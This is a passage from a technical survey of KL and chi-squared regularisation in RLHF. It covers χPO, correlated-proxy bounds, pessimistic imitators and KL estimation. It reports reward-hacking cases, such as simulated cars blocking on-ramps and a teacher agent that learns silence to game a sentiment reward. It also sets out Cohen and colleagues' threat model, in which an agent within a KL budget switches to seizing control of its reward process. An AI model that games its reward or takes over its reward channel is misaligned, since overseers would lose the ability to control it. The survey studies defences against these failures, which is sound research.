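C(π) = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref).

C(π) is 1 for the reference model and 1/p for a policy that always gives a response of reference probability p. Huang and colleagues prove a version of the chi-squared bound for comparisons between one response from π and one from the reference model. The reward model's average error in the difference between the two scores is at most a constant times √C(π) times its root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference model. This root-mean-square error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

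An algorithm needs enough data for every policy it might choose, including those with enormous coverage coefficients, unless it penalises poor coverage. With that penalty, it needs enough data only for the policy it is meant to match.

An example with one prompt and four responses illustrates the difference. The reference model gives response A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D otherwise. A is worth 0.5 and D is worth 0. The developers know only that one of B and C is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that none of the n comparisons includes B or C, in which case the reward model may assign 1 to the worthless one.

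With n = 10,000 and β = 0.054, KL-penalised training on this mistaken reward produces a policy that gives the worthless response half the time. At a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, U rises from 0.25 to 0.75 while V stays at 0.25. Lowering β to 0.04 reduces V to about 0.02. A policy that always answered A would earn 0.5, and the data cover that policy well, with a coverage coefficient of only 2.

A larger β would avoid the failure on this prompt. The full proof, in an appendix, therefore adds a second prompt, on which A beats the other responses by only about 1/log n. Any β large enough for the first prompt keeps the policy too close to the reference model to gain much from this small margin. For any choice of β, the trained policy falls short of always answering A by at least a constant times 1/log n, with constant probability. A chi-squared penalty reduces the shortfall to a constant times 1/√n.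 For n = 10,000, 1/log n is about 0.11 and 1/√n is 0.01.

The formal result covers two related methods, one of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO) with an added imitation term. It assumes that when the data can't separate the two rewards, the algorithm picks the wrong one. The argument also applies to a cap on the mean KL divergence over prompts, because the optimum has the same form as under a penalty. A separate cap for each prompt can do better. In this construction, with n = 10,000, a cap of 0.69 nats on each prompt would let the policy answer A always on the second prompt and 98% of the time on the first. But 0.69 nats is the right cap only because always answering A has a KL divergence of log 2 nats from the reference model, which developers wouldn't know in advance.

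#### The χPO algorithm

Huang and colleagues turn the argument into an algorithm, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. In place of DPO's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

β·( π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) )

and clips differences in this reward to a fixed range. The additional term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the link between reward and policy breaks down.

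For a reward of range B, this change lowers the limit on the optimal policy's likelihood ratio from e^(B/β) to 1 + B/β, or from about 22,000 to 11 when B/β is 10. In the four-response example with n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the combined penalty keeps the probability of the worthless response to about 0.24%.

The main theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with β tuned for π*,

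E_{π*}[V] − E_{π̂}[V] ≤ c·G·e^(2R)·√( C(π*)·log(N/δ)/n ),

where c is a constant, R is the range of V, G limits the differences in implicit reward, and N is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from. Taking π* to be the reference model, whose coverage coefficient is 1, shows that enough data prevent the result from being much worse than the starting point. If nobody knows how to tune β, a default choice gives the same bound with C(π*) in place of its square root.

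The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for R = 5, and cancelling it would take nearly 500 million comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley–Terry model, under which raters almost always prefer the better response when the gap in reward is large, so it is hard to infer the gap's exact size from their choices.

A more serious limitation for safety is that V in this theorem is the score that generated the labels. The guarantee therefore covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors from labellers who reward the wrong thing, such as those who preferred copied summaries in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues. The theorem also requires every preference to come from a single score per response. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences can be circular, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

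The experiment tested χPO on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used. The reference model was a fine-tuned Pythia 1B, and GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
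| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO has a large advantage with weaker regularisation or longer training, but it also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence than DPO did at the same β. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is easier to tune, but not that it beats DPO at the same KL divergence.

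### Defining reward hacking through correlation

A KL budget should help more with a sensible proxy than with a reversed one, so a useful guarantee needs a definition of a sensible proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines U as a proxy for V if the two have a positive correlation r over what the reference policy does. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true utility than the reference policy. Training on −V also makes things worse, but it isn't reward hacking under this definition because −V is negatively correlated with V.

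In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a policy that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their lower bound on true utility follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. Let u and v be U and V after subtracting their reference means and dividing by their reference standard deviations. Because their correlation is r,

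u = r·v + √(1 − r²)·w,

where w has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with v under the reference policy. The average of w under a new policy can't exceed √χ² in size. Solving for v gives

E_π[v] ≥ (1/r)·( E_π[u] − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ).

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, V must rise if the proxy rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations, and a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. With r = 0.5 the threshold is 0.87, which is close to the maximum, since no policy with χ² = 1 can raise the proxy by more than one standard deviation. For the 1-nat policy with χ² of 9,000, the threshold is 41 standard deviations even with r = 0.9.

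Unlike the theorem of Kwa and colleagues for light-tailed rewards, the result doesn't require the error to be independent of utility. It also allows U and V to differ by any amount on responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Developers can measure the proxy gain directly and estimate χ², but they need some observations of V to estimate r. For a chatbot, they could collect careful expert judgements on a sample of the reference model's responses.

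### Actions and the states they lead to

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply χ² to the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The usual KL penalty compares only the action probabilities within each state, so two policies can have a small KL penalty and still end up in very different states.

Their clearest example is a simulated insulin pump. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step. Each decision looks much like one the reference policy might make, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone can't, in general, give a lower bound on true utility like the one above.

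They compared KL with χ² and actions with occupancy in five environments, including pandemic policy, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF with a larger reward model standing in for V. Estimating the occupancy divergence required a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The table shows each method's median true reward over five seeds at its best penalty coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

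| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

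Every penalty, including the ordinary KL penalty on actions, prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference for glucose, where the action penalties did not improve on the reference policy. Switching from KL to χ² mattered less, except in the grid world.

In RLHF the two kinds of penalty are the same, because a chatbot's whole response counts as one action. χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence for χ² in language models. The best coefficients were those with the highest true reward, which developers normally can't observe, so it matters more that χ² and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

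### Guarantees for KL-regularised methods

None of this means that KL regularisation lacks guarantees under misspecification. When the error is within ε on every response, a KL penalty makes small errors matter even less than the limit of 2ε suggests. The policies π_U and π_V then differ only by the factor exp(X/β) and a normalising constant. The variance argument behind Hoeffding's lemma gives

KL(π_U‖π_V) ≤ ε²/(2β²).

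π_U falls short of π_V on the penalised objective for V by exactly β times this divergence. The shortfall is therefore at most ε²/(2β), or 0.01 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5. Because π_V scores at least as well as the reference model on that objective, training on U can't lower the average of V by more than 0.01 from its value under the reference model.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a learner that does not know the rewards in advance. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt, samples a response and observes its true reward plus noise. It then refits its reward model and updates its policy. The true reward function takes values between 0 and 1, but it may not be in the learner's class of N reward functions.

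Regret here is the learner's total shortfall over the T rounds on the penalised objective E[V] − β·KL, relative to π_V, the policy that maximises that objective. The KL penalty applies to the learner's policy as well. Low regret therefore doesn't mean that V is close to its highest achievable value. If β is large, π_V itself stays near the reference model.

The assumed error level, ζ, is the largest error over all prompts and responses for the best reward function in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

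regret ≤ c·(1/β)·( d·log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ² ),

where d measures how many informative observations the learner needs before it can predict rewards reliably. The first term usually grows slowly with T, so its cost per round disappears over time. The second costs up to c·ζ²/β in every round, the same dependence on error and penalty as in the simple calculation. In tasks with H steps, the error term also grows with H³, so ten times as many steps can make it a thousand times larger. The basic algorithm needs to know ζ, although Hong and colleagues describe how an outer procedure could try several values.

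These guarantees are compatible with the failures that Huang and colleagues describe. In the four-response example, a learner that received true rewards would soon give the worthless response, receive no reward and stop giving it. A policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons never gets that correction. Ordinary RLHF is more like the second case, because a frozen reward model scores the new responses.

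The uniform error level ζ is just as important. If no function in the learner's class scores a certain set of responses correctly, ζ is large even if the reference model produces those responses only one time in a million. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that KL regularisation may not be enough under broader kinds of misspecification or heavy-tailed errors. They leave open whether similar regret bounds hold when the error is small only on the responses that the learner's own policies produce.

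## When the reference model only imitates a trusted policy

Every guarantee so far limits only the change from the reference model, so a policy that stays close can keep the reference model's faults. If 5% of the reference model's responses are harmful, training could raise that share to 17% within a budget of 0.1 nats. It could also remove all the harmful responses for about 0.05 nats. The budget allows both outcomes, so which one happens depends on the reward.

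Developers usually accept a reference model because it learned from people whose behaviour they consider safe enough. That behaviour is the trusted policy, written τ. Cohen and colleagues require only that τ avoid the particular outcomes the designers want to prevent. But the reference model only imitates τ, and it may give some probability to actions τ would never take.

### Close to the imitator, far from the original

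KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as distances on a map do: two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues give a simple counterexample for KL as their Proposition 1. Suppose the trusted policy τ never gives response B, the reference model π_ref gives it 1% of the time, and the new policy π is identical to the reference model. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is zero and KL(τ‖π_ref) is 0.01 nats, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite. It stays infinite as long as the reference model ever gives B, however rarely.

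Imitation learning tends to produce this situation. Training makes KL(τ‖π_ref) small, which is an average over τ's own responses. Putting 1% of the probability on B adds only 0.01 nats to this divergence, whereas giving zero probability to a response τ later gave would make it infinite. An unsure imitator therefore does best to leave a little probability on many responses that τ would never give.

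The gap between the two divergences has an exact formula:

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_π[ log( π_ref(y)/τ(y) ) ].

The last term averages the imitator's overestimates over the new policy's responses, and training can move the policy towards responses where the overestimate is large. Suppose τ gives a harmful response once in a billion responses and the imitator gives it once in a thousand. The KL divergence between them, in the direction used for imitation training, is only 0.001 nats. With a budget of 1 nat from the imitator, the new policy can give the harmful response 22% of the time, which puts it about 4.1 nats from τ. A 1-nat budget measured from τ itself would keep the harmful response below 6%.

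If the imitator's probability for each response were at most e^c times τ's, the last term would be at most c, and the trained policy's KL divergence from τ would be at most the budget plus c nats. Ordinary imitation training does not guarantee such a bound.

### A Bayesian imitator in a new situation

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which starts with many candidate models of the trusted policy and gives each a prior weight. As it observes trusted actions, it shifts weight to the candidates that predicted them well, and it predicts the next action with the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. In the version known as Solomonoff induction, the candidates are all the computer programs that output predictions, and a program of ℓ bits has prior weight 2^−ℓ.

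An agent then maximises a utility function U under a KL budget measured from this imitator. U is the imperfect objective the designers gave the agent, so it serves as the proxy reward. Suppose an event E now happens for the first time in the agent's history.

1. For each candidate program, write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and from then on chooses actions with high expected U.
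2. The variant needs some number Δ of extra bits. They describe E, U and the level of utility to aim for, and include a fixed amount of code for the search. The variant's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until E happens, a program and its variant make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all switch to the same optimising policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimising policy gives it.

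The log-ratio between the optimising policy and the imitator is then at most Δ·log 2, so the policy's KL divergence is at most about 0.69Δ nats over the rest of the agent's life. (The paper prints a division by log 2, but its proof gives a multiplication.) If Δ were 20 bits, the agent could switch to near-optimal pursuit of U with a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats. With a budget of 1 nat, it could still do so in up to about 9.5% of cases, the same limit as for any event with a one-in-a-million probability under the imitator.

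The number of trusted actions in the training data doesn't appear in the bound. More examples of ordinary behaviour are evidence against programs that predict it badly, but each variant predicts it exactly as well as the program it came from.

Bounding the reward doesn't help either, because U already lies between 0 and 1. Clipping blocked the exploits in the section on heavy tails because they needed enormous scores. Here the agent needs only a policy that scores well on U and is simple enough for the imitator to assign it non-negligible probability.

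A tight cap on the likelihood ratio would still keep the switch rare. But if the imitator gives the switch a one-in-a-million chance, a log-ratio cap of 14 nats would allow it every time, as would a KL budget of that size.

This is dangerous only if a near-maximal U is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume. They consider an agent that receives its rewards as observations and could permanently secure the maximum by taking control of the process that sets them. If such strategies are the only way to get near-maximal reward and the agent can find them, the budget is safe only if it excludes near-optimal policies. If a high U were harmless, the same theorem would show only that the imitator can be improved.

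### Why more experience barely raises the cost

As the agent's history grows, more of the simple events have already occurred, so E has to be more complicated, which raises Δ. But Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof relies only on the passage of time. The arrival of time step T cannot have happened before, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing T. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is simple to describe. That step could be extremely far away, but a rougher version of the argument works within a realistic lifetime. An agent at step one million soon reaches step 2^20, and an agent at step one billion soon reaches step 2^30. Both exponents fit in five binary digits, so a thousandfold increase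 in experience adds almost no protection.

The agent can also wait until E happens before it diverges from the imitator. Divergence adds up over time, so an agent that copies the imitator until then still has its whole budget. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

Replacing the KL budget with a cap on total variation distance would be worse, even if the reference model were τ itself. Under such a cap, moving one percentage point of probability adds the same distance wherever it goes, so the optimal policy makes only the actions with the highest expected U more likely (Theorem 2). If it made any other action more likely, shifting a little of that added probability to a better action would raise expected U without increasing the distance. The actions with the highest expected U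 can include ones that τ never takes, which any finite KL budget from τ would rule out.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a language model. Their reference model was the openly available Mixtral-8x7B base model, which was trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

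They first tried the usual per-token penalty, but couldn't find a workable coefficient. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent the strategy also kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a cap into the policy. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's proposed distribution with Mixtral's to reach that amount. The total budget rose over the first half of training to either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

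With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more of these small rewards into an episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it used almost all of that budget trying to establish the same pattern, with moderate success. Each agent used its budget mainly at the start, because once a conversation consists of blank lines, Mixtral itself predicts more of them.

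The effect was no weaker in longer conversations. The researchers retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty teacher responses stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20 nats.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the transcript of the agent named first, with 95% margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

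| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The larger budget clearly produced a worse teacher, although a language model made that judgement, and the agents came from only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10 nats, all on one task. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for a claim about well-optimised agents, but the remaining 10-nat results therefore don't show what a typical training run would produce.

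The experiment also has to show that the agent moved further from the people than from their imitator, but the evidence for this is a plausibility argument. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They therefore guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training text, although they couldn't measure that divergence, and the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral. The sentiment reward was also a poor objective for a teacher, so the decline might have happened even with a perfect imitator.

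The paper acknowledges that one link in the theory remains untested. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can describe "maximise U". Silence was probably optimal for this reward, but it is simple because blank lines are an easy pattern to continue. The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget is enough for an agent to turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show, but it doesn't show that such a budget is enough to turn one towards expert planning.

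### From Solomonoff induction to neural networks

Nobody trains Solomonoff inductors. The method is uncomputable, and it considers every program, including ones that plan almost perfectly. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results, but they argue that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so a problem there should worry people who build ever more careful and open-minded predictors. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

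That answer supports the general mechanism better than it supports the numbers. A network can assign probability only to behaviour it can represent. Mixtral can represent a silent teacher, but there is little reason to think it assigns probability to a near-optimal plan to seize control of its own reward. A much stronger base model might. Mixtral was close to the state of the art when Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment and is now far behind it, so repeating the test on current models would be informative.

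The size of Δ also matters. Cohen and colleagues describe its fixed part as small, about the code needed for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but don't give a figure. Even a 125-character program takes 1,000 bits, which would make the bound 693 nats. The theorem would then not show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. It could still matter for the long-running agent described earlier, which uses 4,000 nats in a single task.

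Proposition 1 doesn't depend on any of this. It applies to every imitator that assigns some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take, and language models assign some probability to nearly every output.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator ranks the candidate models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. If five remaining models give an action probabilities between 11% and 44%, the imitator uses 11%.

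These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. It mostly asks when the candidates disagree and otherwise mostly acts alone.

The budget now transfers to the trusted policy. Write π_pess for the pessimistic imitator and suppose that the correct model of τ is among the credible candidates. A minimum over a set can't exceed any member of it, so π_pess(y) ≤ τ(y) for every action y. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, and therefore

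KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖π_pess).

Every policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator π_pess is also within b nats of the trusted policy τ, because the ceiling c on the imitator's overestimates is zero. Anything τ would never do also has probability zero under π_pess, so no policy with a finite KL budget can do it. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I might never do".

The correct model stays among the credible candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires α to be at most 10^−8. Developers don't know w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. Their proof also assumes that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly, which they consider infeasible in many real settings.

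A small α keeps more candidates on the list and so produces more disagreement, which uses up the KL budget of a policy that is not allowed to ask for help. If the pessimistic probabilities sum to only one half at some step, any policy that must act there has a divergence of at least 0.69 nats, and 15 such steps exceed a budget of 10 nats. If the probabilities are all zero, no finite budget is enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally by handing the decision to a person.

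How often it would ask is uncertain. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time, is at most

|A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Requests for help must therefore become rare eventually, but the limit grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. In a simulation, their imitator learned to pass on three clients' restaurant preferences from about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average and no client left. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so it asked in about 4% of those. If all the candidates started with equal weight, the proven limit would be about 2 × 10^50. The proof says very little about the practical cost, and a simulation in which the true model is on the list from the start says little about human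 demonstrators.

An earlier pessimistic agent, described in an Alignment Forum post by michaelcohen, had a similar problem. As one reader of the post pointed out, Cohen conceded that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor and be useless.

The largest obstacle is computation, because nobody can track the posterior weights of all programs. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate the method. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but when catastrophe is possible, they won't endorse using one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis about the demonstrator.

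### Versions that can run today

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that works with ordinary models and uses a similar kind of pessimism. The user assumes that at least s of k models are safe, but doesn't know which. In each round, the algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives that response. It accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it hasn't accepted a response after R rounds, it abstains. For any set of harmful responses, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

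A policy that meets a KL budget measured from this algorithm's accepted responses would also meet a slightly larger budget measured from the average of the safe models. If Z is the chance that a round accepts a response, then any response is at most 1/Z times as probable among the accepted responses as under that average. A policy within b nats of the accepted responses is therefore within b + log(1/Z) nats of the average. With three models, two of them safe and sharing 20% of their probability, Z is at least 0.1, so the increase is at most 2.3 nats.

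Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so their probabilities were identical, and the unsafe source assigned probability 1 to its own images and zero to all others. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could also be as high as 12%.

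Separate language models may overlap very little in the outputs they are likely to produce, because each phrases the same answer in its own way. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the output, in which case the algorithm almost always abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. After R rejections, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates that had the best chance of acceptance. Neither method helps if all the models share a fault, as models trained on similar text could. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks already work across many models.

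Other researchers have kept the requests for help but dropped the Bayesian methods. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, then their agent's rate of asking and its total excess risk over the mentor's both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also has the agent act alone only in familiar states. Transferring a KL budget requires probabilities that are guaranteed to stay below the mentor's own, and neither result provides them.

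The pessimistic imitator addresses errors in the reference model, but pessimism can also be used to address errors in the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without KL regularisation, because the KL term excluded good policies along with bad ones.

Even a perfect imitator would limit what the agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently superhuman performance" but not the best possible. In a LessWrong discussion of their paper, one reader objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what its demonstrators couldn't. Another participant argued that people can judge results beyond their own abilities, such as a won chess game or a cure for malaria, even when no person would have tried the steps that led there. An imitator that asks for help at every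 unfamiliar step would have to ask throughout such a project, and the demonstrator might not know the answers.

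## How the budget is set and measured in practice

The earlier guarantees assume that KL(π‖π_ref) stays below a known limit, but most training code doesn't enforce one. Cohen and colleagues built a cap into their agent's policy. More often, developers choose a penalty, watch the average divergence over sampled responses and stop when the model looks good. This procedure doesn't guarantee a limit on the final model's divergence for every prompt.

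### Choosing the penalty

The simplest method keeps β constant and subtracts each token's share of the response's KL penalty from that token's reward. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They rescaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model, so at β = 0.1 each nat of divergence incurs a penalty of a tenth of a standard deviation. If rewards were normally distributed under the reference model, the optimal policy would be 1/(2β²) nats from it, which is 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 556 at β = 0.03. Training may end well before the policy reaches this optimum, in which case both the penalty and the length of the run limit the divergence.

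Developers choose β by trying different values and comparing the results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports poor human ratings with a coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. This method finds the value that produces the text people rate highest, which is not necessarily one that keeps harm below a chosen level.

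Ziegler and colleagues also used an adaptive penalty, which steers the measured divergence towards a target. At each step, their controller computes the relative error, limits it to 20% in either direction and adjusts β:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ),  β ← β·(1 + 0.1·e).

If the divergence is twice the target, β rises by 2% at each step. At that rate, doubling β takes 35 steps. Raising it a billionfold, to match a proxy reward like the one in Kwa and colleagues' PPO experiment, would take more than 1,000 steps.

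The controller reacts only after the policy has moved. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with adaptive KL control in which the reward began to fall midway through training. The policy had moved so far from the reference model that the penalty dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but diverged much further from the reference model.

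Early stopping comes closer to a cap, because developers save the model at intervals and keep a checkpoint whose measured divergence is below a limit. But the measurement is still an average over a sample of prompts and responses, and developers are more likely to choose a checkpoint whose divergence has been underestimated.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so developers sample responses from the new policy and average a quantity computed from both models' probabilities. Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) compares three such quantities, called k1, k2 and k3. Here, w denotes π_ref(y)/π(y), the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The table gives his results for pairs of normal distributions, with bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true divergence.

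| Estimator | Value for one sample | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½·(log w)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The plain log-ratio, k1, is correct on average but negative for many samples, so an estimate from a small batch can be negative even though the true divergence never is. The k3 estimator adds w − 1, which averages zero over the new policy's responses, so the mean doesn't change. Because log w never exceeds w − 1, k3 is never negative. In the 0.005-nat example, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3.

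PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains that k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy whose divergence it measures. On other tokens, it is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so after the first update, the responses came from a slightly older policy than the one being trained.

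#### What sampling misses

Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful response from 10^−12 to 10^−3. This adds about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence (0.001 × log(10^9) − 0.001). A sample of 500 responses then has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of including no harmful one.

If the harmful response is absent from a sample of 500, k1 gives −0.001 nats and k3 gives 0.0000005. If it appears once, both give about 0.04 nats, twice the true value of 0.02, so no sample of this size gives an estimate near the true value. The advantage of k3 also nearly disappears, since the standard deviation for a single response is 0.62 nats for k3 and 0.66 for k1.

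The sample doesn't provide an upper limit on the divergence either. If none of 500 sampled responses is harmful, up to 0.6% of the model's responses could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. If the reference model gave those harmful responses a probability of e^−1000, as it might for one particular long string, they would add about 6 nats to the divergence. A developer can't rule this out by looking at the responses in the sample, because the log-ratio of an unseen response has no known maximum.

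One improvement is to sample only the text so far and compute the divergence of the next token exactly, over the whole vocabulary. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* introduces an estimator that does this using Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. If the harmful response differs from the others in its first token, this calculation gives the full 0.02 nats in every sample. But suppose both models begin with an unusual phrase once in a thousand responses, and only the new policy then continues with harmful instructions. The calculation detects the change only if a sample contains that phrase, and there is again a 61% chance that none of 500 samples does.

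How a developer samples text after training also affects the divergence. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, whose total probability reaches p, and rescales their probabilities. With p = 0.7, this can move the output as much as log(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats per token from the trained policy, so a divergence measured without top-p sampling is for a different distribution from the one that produces the text. Ziegler and colleagues avoided a similar mismatch by building their lower sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, into the reference model before training.

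### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training can penalise the divergence incorrectly even when the estimate of it is accurate. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) popularised the second approach, usually with the k3 estimator.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares the gradients of these versions with the gradient of the true KL divergence, using responses from the current policy.

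| Estimator | Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Biased | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

k1 fails in the loss because its derivative for a sampled token is the derivative of log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The term therefore adds noise to training but does not, on average, pull the policy towards the reference model.

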